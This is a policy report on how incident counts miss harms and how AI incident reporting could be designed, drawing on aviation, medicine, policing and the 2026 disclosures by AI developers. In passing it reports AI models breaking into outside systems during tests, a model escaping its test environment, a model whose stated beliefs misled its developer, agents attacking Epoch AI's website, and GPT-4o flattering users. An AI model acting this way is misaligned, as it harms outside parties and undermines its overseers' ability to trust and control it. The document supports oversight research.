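Companies disclosed much more in 2026 than the law clearly required, and there is a good case that this helped. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's search probably led to the discoveries at Meta and Google. Anthropic told victims about break-ins they had not noticed. It then published a fourth case, which showed that its first search had been incomplete, and released a transcript of the run involving the malicious software package so that others could study it.

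Both companies also gave up some control over how their incidents were described. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its models' behaviour during the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with the investigators. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out rules for future disclosures and described six more examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

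The disclosures can also be read less favorably, as evidence that companies decide what outsiders see. OpenAI named its models only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Meta and Google confirmed their cases after reporters had already learned of them. Anthropic's October report did not identify the government systems involved, but officials did. GovAI adds that the voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered.

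The developers that used Irregular's tests can be roughly compared, because Irregular says each of them knew about the same kind of fault by the end of July. Anthropic had published its cases by 30 July, while Google said nothing publicly until 18 September. Google's break-ins were much like Anthropic's, which suggests that the timing of disclosure depended more on the company than on the incident. However, the comparison covers only a handful of companies, and Anthropic may have been more willing to disclose its cases because it had found them itself.

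OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published the most about their incidents, were also the companies that received requests from the EU's AI Office. Reports of the coming investigations mention neither Meta nor Google. The AI Office may simply have started with the most serious cases, but a company deciding whether to publish its next incident will notice which companies are facing a fine. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing may do little to reassure such a company.

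Voluntary rules also let companies classify their own incidents. OpenAI's framework covers misalignment, and Google said it had kept quiet because there was no misalignment. Anthropic's cases show that a company's classification can change. In July it described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests and studying the models' internal activity, it had concluded that Claude's actions were misaligned and that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Under a rule that covered only misalignment, Anthropic could have left all three incidents unreported in July.

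## Which institutional features go with fuller counts

Google decided that its model's break-ins were not misalignment, and one US hospital decided that a patient's gut infection was not its responsibility. In both cases, the organisation that might be blamed also decided whether the event counted. The table compares the main cases by who decides what counts and by other features that could affect how complete a count is.

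| Case | Who reports | Who decides what counts | Can outsiders check? | Does anyone search? | Is exposure known? | Penalty for silence | Cost of candour | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes on ISIS | Military units, residents, monitors | The military | Yes, once they can reach the site | Monitors and reporters; the military rarely | Roughly, from strike logs | None fixed | Blame for one's own side | About 17% of Airwars' minimum acknowledged |
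| Side effects of medicines | Doctors, patients, drug companies | The doctor or patient at first | Yes, with health records | Yes, in some health records | In insurance claims, not in reports | None for most US doctors | Time, fear of lawsuits | About 6% reported (median) |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers | The manufacturer at first | Hardly; complaints stay with the company | Sometimes, after an inspection | Rarely | Seizure or prosecution, weakly enforced | Recalls, lawsuits | 71% of filed reports on time; unfiled events unknown |
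| US hospitals | Staff, then the hospital | The hospital | Federal reviewers can, from charts | Increasingly | Yes, from patient numbers | Little enforcement | Blame, lawsuits | 14% recorded in 2008, 35–51% in 2018 |
| Killings by police | Police, through the states | The police at first | Yes, through the news | Only while statisticians ran a news search | Not part of the count | Part of a grant, never withheld | Scrutiny of officers | 36–49% recorded in 2003–09 and 2011 |
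| Automated-vehicle crashes | Companies | The regulator | Partly; companies can withhold details | Many cars send data, but companies need not search | Only if the company publishes its mileage | Large fines | Recalls, bad publicity | Not measured |
| Aviation near misses (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, crew | The reporter | No, once analysts remove the names | No, though flight data exist | No | None | Low, within ten days | Not measured |
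| AI developers' break-ins | Developers | The developer, under narrow laws | Only if a victim notices | Some companies, since July 2026 | Number of test runs, at Anthropic | Fines possible in the EU | Investigations, lawsuits | None of nine became public through a mandatory report |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the cases, because the gaps were measured in different ways. Airwars' minimum contains some errors, the 6% depends on how hard researchers looked for mild reactions, and the 71% leaves out events that companies never reported. The hospital figures include minor harms, while the police figures cover only deaths.

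Outsiders also tend to check the systems they already distrust, which would make the known gaps larger than average. But they need a second source of evidence, so a company that holds all the records may escape checking however bad its count is. A count can have a gap that nobody has measured, and Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the main problems with incident counts. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

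The table has only eight cases, and the features tend to occur together, so it can't show which feature leads to fuller counts. Better evidence comes from places that changed how reporting worked.

### How strong the evidence is

The grades below rate the evidence that a feature makes a count fuller. "Strong" means the evidence is an experiment or verified extra cases. "Moderate" means the count changed after a reform, but the change could have other explanations. "Weak" means the evidence is an association or a plausible argument.

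| Feature | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Active search | Verified cases that nobody had reported | Strong |
| Second count by an independent body | A randomised experiment, though on pollution | Strong |
| Protection for reporters | Before and after, with several changes at once | Moderate |
| Permanent staff and records | Before and after, with several changes at once | Moderate |
| Definition the reporter does not control | Known exclusions, but no test of a new definition | Weak |
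| Enforced deadlines | Association | Weak |
| Publication of each incident | Individual cases in which outsiders found gaps | Weak |
| Known exposure | Helps people interpret a count, but adds no cases | None |

The evidence for active search is the simplest. If a search turns up a death that nobody had reported and a coroner confirms it, the old count was too low by at least one, whatever else changed that year. A rise in the total is less conclusive. Banks and colleagues attribute a 39% increase in recorded police homicides between 2009 and 2011 to new search methods, but police may also have killed more people. Statisticians checked the results of the later news search death by death, so that evidence doesn't have this weakness.

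### Independent counts

The best test of an independent second count took place in Gujarat, a state in western India where highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned an auditor to each plant in that half, paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, and had an independent team repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

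Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely, and the plants then polluted less. The improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, because some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the independent readings contributed. Emissions are also easier to check than most harms, because a second team can return to the same chimney a week or two later.

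*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) supports the same idea with a different method. It compares air-quality readings in China just before and just after automatic monitors were introduced to stop suspected tampering by local officials. Actual pollution was unlikely to have changed much in that time, but reported levels of PM10, a common type of particle pollution, immediately rose 35% and stayed higher. An earlier version of the study found that underreporting tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

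The closest evidence on counts of events, rather than readings, comes from audits of how police in England and Wales record reported crimes. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, a report by the official police inspectorate, HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crime in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. For violent crime, the share rose from 66.9% to 93.6%. Repeated outside audits probably helped, but inspectors audited every force, so there is no unaudited group for comparison. HMICFRS also switched after 2014 from measuring the police as a whole to measuring each force, so the figures for the two periods may not be fully comparable.

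### Protection for reporters

The early history of aviation's reporting system complicates the case for a safe harbour for AI companies, whose supporters often point to aviation. The FAA's own 1975 scheme offered pilots and controllers immunity from discipline if they reported promptly, according to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces distrust of the scheme partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, because people who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated or omitted the data.

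NASA took over in 1976 and received 16,000 reports in under three years. Immunity was evidently not enough when pilots had to report to the agency that could punish them. But the new system also promised anonymity, and pilots' organisations that had opposed the first scheme now urged their members to take part, so the move to NASA may not be the only reason pilots reported more.

Immunity also prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, according to the FAA, compared with 324 that the agency completed. A congressman replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed. In 1979 the FAA limited immunity, which had covered everyone involved in an incident, to the person who filed the report. Reports still grew from about 5,000 a year to more than 30,000 by 2000, so reporting probably did not depend on the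 broader immunity. AOPA says that about 42% of reports do not involve broken rules.

The figure for 2000 comes from *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small's review of 25 reporting systems outside medicine. From published research and interviews with the systems' directors, they concluded that successful systems offer immunity, confidentiality, independent collection, quick feedback and an easy way to report, and have lasting support from leaders. Yet of the 12 systems they describe in detail, only four clearly offered immunity, while all 12 were confidential or anonymous. They had no measured reporting rates and no group of failed systems for comparison, so they could identify features that well-regarded systems share but not which ones made the systems work.

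### Staff and records

Official counts can also omit reports that people have already sent. In the early 1980s the FAA fired about three quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike, then cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. According to *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore 1987), a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never entered the database. Some had never reached headquarters, and others were missing because staff logged reports only after investigating them and had not investigated them all.

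The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Its database had contained about 60% of the reports in the first year and 51% in the second, so a 24% increase between the two years had looked like a 5% increase. From January 1985 the agency required field offices to send every preliminary report to one central point, where staff logged it on arrival. This is good evidence that better record-keeping helps produce fuller counts, because the missing reports existed on paper. It is also evidence that outside checks help, since the FAA fixed the problem only after the consumer group exposed it.

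The effect of permanent staff is harder to judge. Federal records of deaths in custody became less complete after experienced statisticians lost responsibility for them, but that was not the only change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists staff to review reports among the conditions for a working system. It cites an estimate that running the US system for mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Richards and colleagues point out that AI incident databases have no equivalent of the specialist teams that investigate the incidents in aviation databases.

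### Definitions, deadlines and publication

*Definitions* can remove cases from a count, as the Pentagon's did with the boat deaths. There is less evidence that a better definition would bring the cases back. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that nuclear and aviation regulators use clear criteria and include warning signs even if no harm occurred, but it doesn't measure how many events get reported. Clear rules weren't enough in England and Wales. According to the UK government, inspectors in 2014 were checking all 43 police forces against recording standards that already existed, yet those forces had failed to record about a fifth of crime.

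Barach and Small cite research suggesting that broad, even ambiguous definitions help people discover risks that existing categories miss. The FAA, for example, accepted a report from any pilot who believed a near-collision had occurred, whatever the distance between the aircraft. This helped identify hazards but made the yearly total hard to interpret.

There is little direct evidence on *enforced deadlines*, partly because regulators rarely enforce them. Becton Dickinson's search of its old records after an inspection suggests pressure can work, but that was one company, and it disputes that it reported late.

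*Publishing each incident* helps outsiders find what is missing. Airwars could identify the missing strikes in Yemen because the Pentagon had listed the ones it accepted, and the consumer group needed the FAA's individual reports. But publication might discourage companies from reporting, and no study in these cases measured the overall effect. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't require anyone to make the incident reports public.

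### Why neither a duty nor good faith is enough

A legal duty to report is not enough by itself to produce a full count. Device manufacturers had such a duty and sent about 400,000 reports more than six months late. Hospitals were required to report eight of the harmful events in the 2018 sample to state governments and reported only one. In Gujarat, factories could be closed for not filing an audit and auditors could lose the right to work for cheating, but false readings were common until someone checked them.

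Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They suggest that reporting systems may work better when reporters want to fix the risks, or when the systems include a safe harbour or other incentives. Mandatory reporting is still useful, as NHTSA's crash reports show.

Good faith doesn't guarantee a full count either, because people can report only the harm they notice and recognise. Most doctors gain nothing by hiding side effects, but they report few of them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models missed one. Airwars, which exists to record civilian deaths, missed some in Qaiyara.

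### When better reporting looks like worse safety

An organisation that improves its reporting can appear to have become more dangerous. After the FAA repaired its log, near-collision reports kept rising, and the press took this as a sign that air safety was declining. Yet there were only 24 mid-air collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and none involved an airliner.

Some of the later increase may have been real. Near misses in which an airliner came within 100 feet of another aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986, and the new logging rules applied in both years. Numbers this small can change by chance, but the National Transportation Safety Board cited the rise, among other factors, when it recommended reducing air traffic in the summer of 1987.

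The UK government anticipated the same problem with crime. Before the inspectors published their full results in 2014, it warned that their work might increase recorded crime, and said that an increase due to better recording "should be welcomed". Officials who expect to be judged on the raw count have a reason to resist changes that would make it more complete.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

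Harms go uncounted for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one case may do nothing in another. An air strike leaves bodies and a ruined building, but people on the ground may not know whose aircraft dropped the bomb. A patient can feel a side effect without knowing that a medicine caused it. If an AI model breaks into a company's systems and the company never notices, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs.

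The table follows the six filters in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel, and divides two of them where different cases need different remedies.

| Where the harm is lost | Example | Remedy that fits | Remedy that would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A near miss that neither pilot notices | Automatic records, and staff who search them | Immunity for reporters |
| Attribution: unknown cause | A heart attack in someone taking a painkiller | Comparing people who took the drug with people who did not | A stricter duty on doctors |
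| Attribution: disputed author | A house in Mosul, where more than one air force was bombing | Complete strike logs, and site visits by people outside the unit | A shorter reporting form |
| Recording | A field report that never reaches headquarters | A central log that staff fill in on arrival | A broader definition |
| Disclosure by a person | A pilot's mistake | A confidential recipient with no power to punish | A news search |
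| Disclosure by a company | Complaints in a device maker's files | Inspections, and a heavier penalty for hiding an event than for reporting it late | Training in how to fill in the form |
| Capture | An arrest-related death that one local paper covered | A wide news search, then checks with police and coroners | A deadline for companies |
| Scope | Deaths on boats that officials classify as lawful | A definition set by an outside body | Better detection |

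Many harms could be lost at more than one of these points, and the weakest one usually deserves attention first. Suppose a company notices 20% of its incidents and reports half of those, so 10% reach the regulator. A law that made it report every incident it noticed would double that share to 20%. Monitoring that caught every incident would raise it to 50%, if the company still reported only half.

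Federal reviewers who checked hospitals' records could tell which step in recording harm was the weakest, because they started from harms in patients' charts and, for each one the hospital hadn't recorded, asked why. The total number of recorded harms can't show this.

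## How AI incident reporting could avoid these biases

Outsiders could check an AI company's incident reports the way federal reviewers checked hospitals' reports, by finding harms in the company's logs and seeing which ones it had reported. Most published proposals start instead with who must report what, and to whom. The US government is working on that now. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents.

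### The main proposals

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, in response to that summer's break-ins by AI models. Lawmakers should:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something
- specify what data developers must keep
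- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

Other proposals focus more on who reports incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes requiring companies to report certain incidents, giving everyone else a voluntary channel, and making it easy for the public to report. Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor asked for advice, suggest a similar mix of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, but would start with a short list of reportable harms.

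*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a standard form that the OECD has drawn up. The form has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, and countries with different laws could all use it. A form doesn't bring in reports by itself, but it makes it easier to tell whether two lists contain the same event.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting in nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They don't recommend a single system. They found that few systems are designed both to help an industry learn from its mistakes and to hold someone accountable for them, because people who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer a report. AI may therefore need separate systems for the two purposes.

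### Which events to report

Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four kinds of event in the state laws require actual harm. Companies therefore mainly have to report events that the government would hear about anyway. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill proposed in Congress in June 2026, would set a lower threshold. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), developers of certain models would have seven days to report events such as a model trying to evade controls, gain unauthorised access or resist a shutdown, and fines could reach $2 million. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as a reportable event.

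Including near misses could greatly increase the number of reports. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a rule that covered every incident could produce a hundred times as many reports as one limited to major harm. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition.

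That advice is compatible with GovAI's, because a definition can cover only a few kinds of event without requiring that anyone get hurt. For example, a company might have to report every time its model enters an outside system without permission. It would not have to judge, as Google did, whether the event was serious or showed misalignment.

The exact wording of reporting rules matters too. Some US states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study that found consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole. The study measured complaints, so it can't show how many more breaches companies reported.

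A lower threshold does little to capture slow, diffuse harms. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that thresholds work better for deaths and property damage, which are easy to count, than for harms that build up gradually or fall mainly on marginalised groups. A credit-scoring model's bias shows up only when someone compares error rates across thousands of applicants, so regularly collected statistics would detect such harms better than incident reports.

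One reason to include tests is that all nine break-ins in the summer's disclosures happened during them, so a rule limited to released products would have missed every one. Arnold and Llerena also expect developers to keep using their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. New York's law covers some internal use. Its form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the form is only for critical safety incidents, so it would leave out most break-ins like those of 2026.

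Any such duty should also require a minimum amount of searching. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company required to report only what its risk assessments turn up has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has the same problem.

### Who should report, and who should investigate

People outside a company often know about harms that the company doesn't, just as residents and monitors knew about deaths that the US military had missed. New York's channel will accept reports from the public, but a government website may not attract many. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had reported problems with products had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. A better rule might require chatbot companies to offer a complaint form and pass on any complaint that meets the definition of an incident.

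The evidence for safe harbours comes mainly from aviation, and the model doesn't always transfer to other industries. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. AI companies compete fiercely. Trade unions helped run some of aviation's other schemes, but AI companies have almost none. So GovAI's suggestion to pilot safe harbours first seems sensible.

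Independent investigators would need much more than the initial report. New York requires that report to include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. After the Hugging Face incident, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists records that could answer such questions: logs of the agent's activity and written reasoning, documents on how the developer built and trained it, and details of the tools it used.

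Rules on preserving data should come before or alongside any duty to report. Wei and Heim note that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which could leave investigators without the logs they need.

Investigations mostly explain cases already recorded, but they can also uncover new ones. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Dixon and Frase worked, recommends an independent agency partly because some facts about an incident may not be apparent when a company first reports it.

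### Auditing the logs

A random audit of logs can estimate how many incidents go unreported, which even a well-designed reporting rule can't show. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot encourages self-harm and how many of those conversations the company reports. An auditor writes down exactly what counts, then gets a numbered index of every conversation in the period from the company, and only then picks conversations at random. Two trained readers judge each one without knowing whether the company reported it. The auditor then looks up the harmful ones in the company's reports, and the share that appears there is an estimate of the reporting rate.

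Harmful conversations are rare, so software should sort the logs first. Readers then check a large share of the conversations it flags and a small share of the rest. Here is a made-up month:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 9,980,000 |
| Number read | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful ones found | 400 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful total | 4,000 | 499 |
| Harmful ones found that the company had reported | 120 | 0 |

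Readers checked a tenth of the flagged conversations and found 400 harmful ones, which represent 4,000. They checked one in 499 of the others and found a single harmful one, which represents 499. The company had reported 120 of the 400, which represent 1,200. The reporting rate is therefore 1,200 / 4,499, or about 27%.

Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from that one unflagged conversation. Allowing for chance alone, the software could have missed anywhere from about 13 to 2,800 harmful conversations, which would put the reporting rate between 18% and 30%. An auditor who read only flagged conversations would estimate the rate at 30% and could not tell how many harmful conversations the software had missed.

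Reading transcripts at random is a poor way to find extremely rare events. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, its software left about 472 million unflagged. If an auditor read 10,000 of those at random and found nothing, there could still be as many as 140,000 break-ins among the rest. It would be better for the auditor to hide realistic, made-up break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the company's search finds. The auditor would also need an inventory of all the company's logs, because a search can't find incidents in logs it doesn't cover.

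The company could do most of the record review itself if independent reviewers repeated a random share of it, as inspectors did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice require monitoring of some AI products after release, so some of the records should already exist in Europe.

### When reports rise and harm falls

An audit every year would let a regulator correct the trend as well as the total. Suppose two annual audits give these results:

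| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 150 |
| Reporting rate | 25% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 400 | 300 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 15 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 40 | 20 |

Incidents had fallen by a quarter and the risk per conversation had halved, but someone who saw only the reports would think that incidents had risen by half.

The regulator can be more confident if the audits are larger. Suppose each audit found 80 incidents, of which the company had reported 20 in the first year and 40 in the second. The reporting rates would be the same as in the table, but the true change in incidents could be anything from a fall of about half to a slight rise. The regulator would need to find several hundred incidents a year to be sure of an improvement, which for events this rare would mean searching almost all the logs.

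Records of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife in the United States show a similar pattern. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, reported that recorded strikes rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013. But strikes that damaged the aircraft, which are harder to overlook, fell from 764 in 2000 to 605 in 2013. AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* reports that an estimated 47% of strikes reached the national database in 2009–13, up from 42% in the previous five years. That increase in reporting would raise the count by only about 12%, so more flights and more birds probably contributed too. The reporting rate also depends on which strikes are counted, since Wei and Heim cite a figure of 91% from the same study for commercial aircraft.

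### Matching separate lists

When incidents leave no trace in a developer's logs, or the developer refuses an audit, a regulator can use capture-recapture on lists from different sources. For break-ins by AI agents, one list could come from developers and another from victims who report to a cybersecurity agency.

Staff would first remove duplicates from each list and limit both to the same period and kind of event. They would then match entries by date, victim, method of entry and, if known, the model. Two people should do this separately and mark any doubtful matches. Suppose developers report 60 break-ins, victims report 40, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100, of which 24 are on neither list. If six of the matches are doubtful, excluding them raises the estimate to 133, and staff should publish both figures.

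The two lists must also be independent. If a developer tells victims about break-ins they had not noticed, as Anthropic did, and the victims then report them to the agency, the extra overlap makes the estimate too low. To avoid this, the victims' list should include only break-ins that victims discovered themselves, so the form has to ask how they found out.

Several of the proposals would make matching easier. The OECD's form would give both lists the same basic fields, and better attribution of AI agents would let victims name the developer. Anonymous reporting makes matching harder, but the body that receives the reports could keep the identifying details confidential and use them only for matching.

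Staff also have to agree on what counts as one incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the unsolved questions. For example, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering to users, which could count as one incident or millions. Staff could record the fault once, along with the number of conversations affected.

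### What developers can measure, and where logs fail

A company that runs its own chatbot can count the conversations and see which model version each one used. If it discovers a new kind of failure, it can search last year's conversations for it, as Anthropic did with its old tests. It can therefore calculate harm per use and check whether an update helped. By contrast, the maker of a surgical stapler doesn't know how often surgeons use it, and usually hears about a misfire only if someone complains.

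A developer loses most of these advantages if it releases an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because it has no logs of that use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that build products on such models. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that websites hosting the models publish the number of downloads or queries as a rough measure of exposure.

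To protect users' privacy, a company should limit what it keeps and who can read it. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their crimes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, because others can sometimes still work out who a user is. As a partial solution, an auditor's program could run on the company's own computers and send back only totals, as in the FDA's Sentinel system. A few vetted readers could also check a sample on site. If a company promises some customers that it won't store their conversations, auditors can't check those conversations, so the company should publish how much of its traffic they make up.

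Many harms happen after the conversation ends. A log may show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, but not whether the user took it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that companies running agents may not see the agents' effects on others. Users, hospitals and victims have to supply the missing information.

Automatic monitoring also misses problems that people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study wasn't limited to incidents that hurt someone, so the share could be higher or lower among those that did.

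### Objections to wider reporting

Regulators could receive more trivial reports than they can handle, especially if software files reports automatically. To limit this, companies could report serious events individually and send monthly totals for the rest. Some of the FDA's summary reports on medical devices understated the number of events, so companies should state exactly how many events each total covers and keep the records so that an auditor can check a random sample.

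*A frank report could help someone sue.* Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. The survey measured only stated intentions, but companies could plausibly have the same worry. A law could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs available, so victims would lose no evidence they have now. The law should not protect a company that deliberately hid an incident or reported it only after someone else had found it.

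*Publication could help attackers.* A detailed account of how a model escaped from its test environment might help someone repeat it. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general information about risks, but warn the companies that can fix a specific weakness before disclosing it more widely. A public entry could immediately give the date, the kind of event and the harm, which would be enough for outsiders to notice a missing case. The technical details could be added after a fix.

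Reporting rules could burden small companies. A company with few incidents would spend little on reporting them, but it would have to learn the rules even if nothing went wrong. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single short form would help companies of every size. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss exempting firms below a certain size, as workplace safety rules partly do for those with ten or fewer employees. However, a small firm can run an agent that reaches millions of people. Matias and Zhang would base duties on what an AI system can do unsupervised, where people use it and which tools it has, instead of on the computing power used to train it. This would be fairer, but those criteria are harder to define.

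*The most candid company gets the blame.* This may be the most serious objection, since the EU questioned the two companies that had published the most about their break-ins. Arnold and Llerena expect this to continue as long as reporting is mostly voluntary. They suggest sometimes letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports. That would protect companies that look hard for problems, but it would also stop customers from comparing them. It would be better to publish each company's number of reports alongside its audited reporting rate, the share of its incidents that get reported. A company with 150 reports and a rate of 50% would then look safer than one of the same size with 100 reports and a rate of 25%, because the first would have had about 300 incidents and the second about 400.

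A company is also more likely to be frank about an incident if it expects someone else to publish an account. In October 2026, AI agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Trajectory described its own failures in detail. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this to each side's certainty that the other would publish. This is only one case, and both organisations had reputations to protect. The expectation of a second account also depends on the victim knowing about the incident.

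A financial incentive could encourage developers to report incidents that nobody else has noticed. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Someone would have to judge good faith, and a company that files no reports may have had no incidents or may have left them unreported. The scheme's managers could audit the company's logs to find out which before returning the money.
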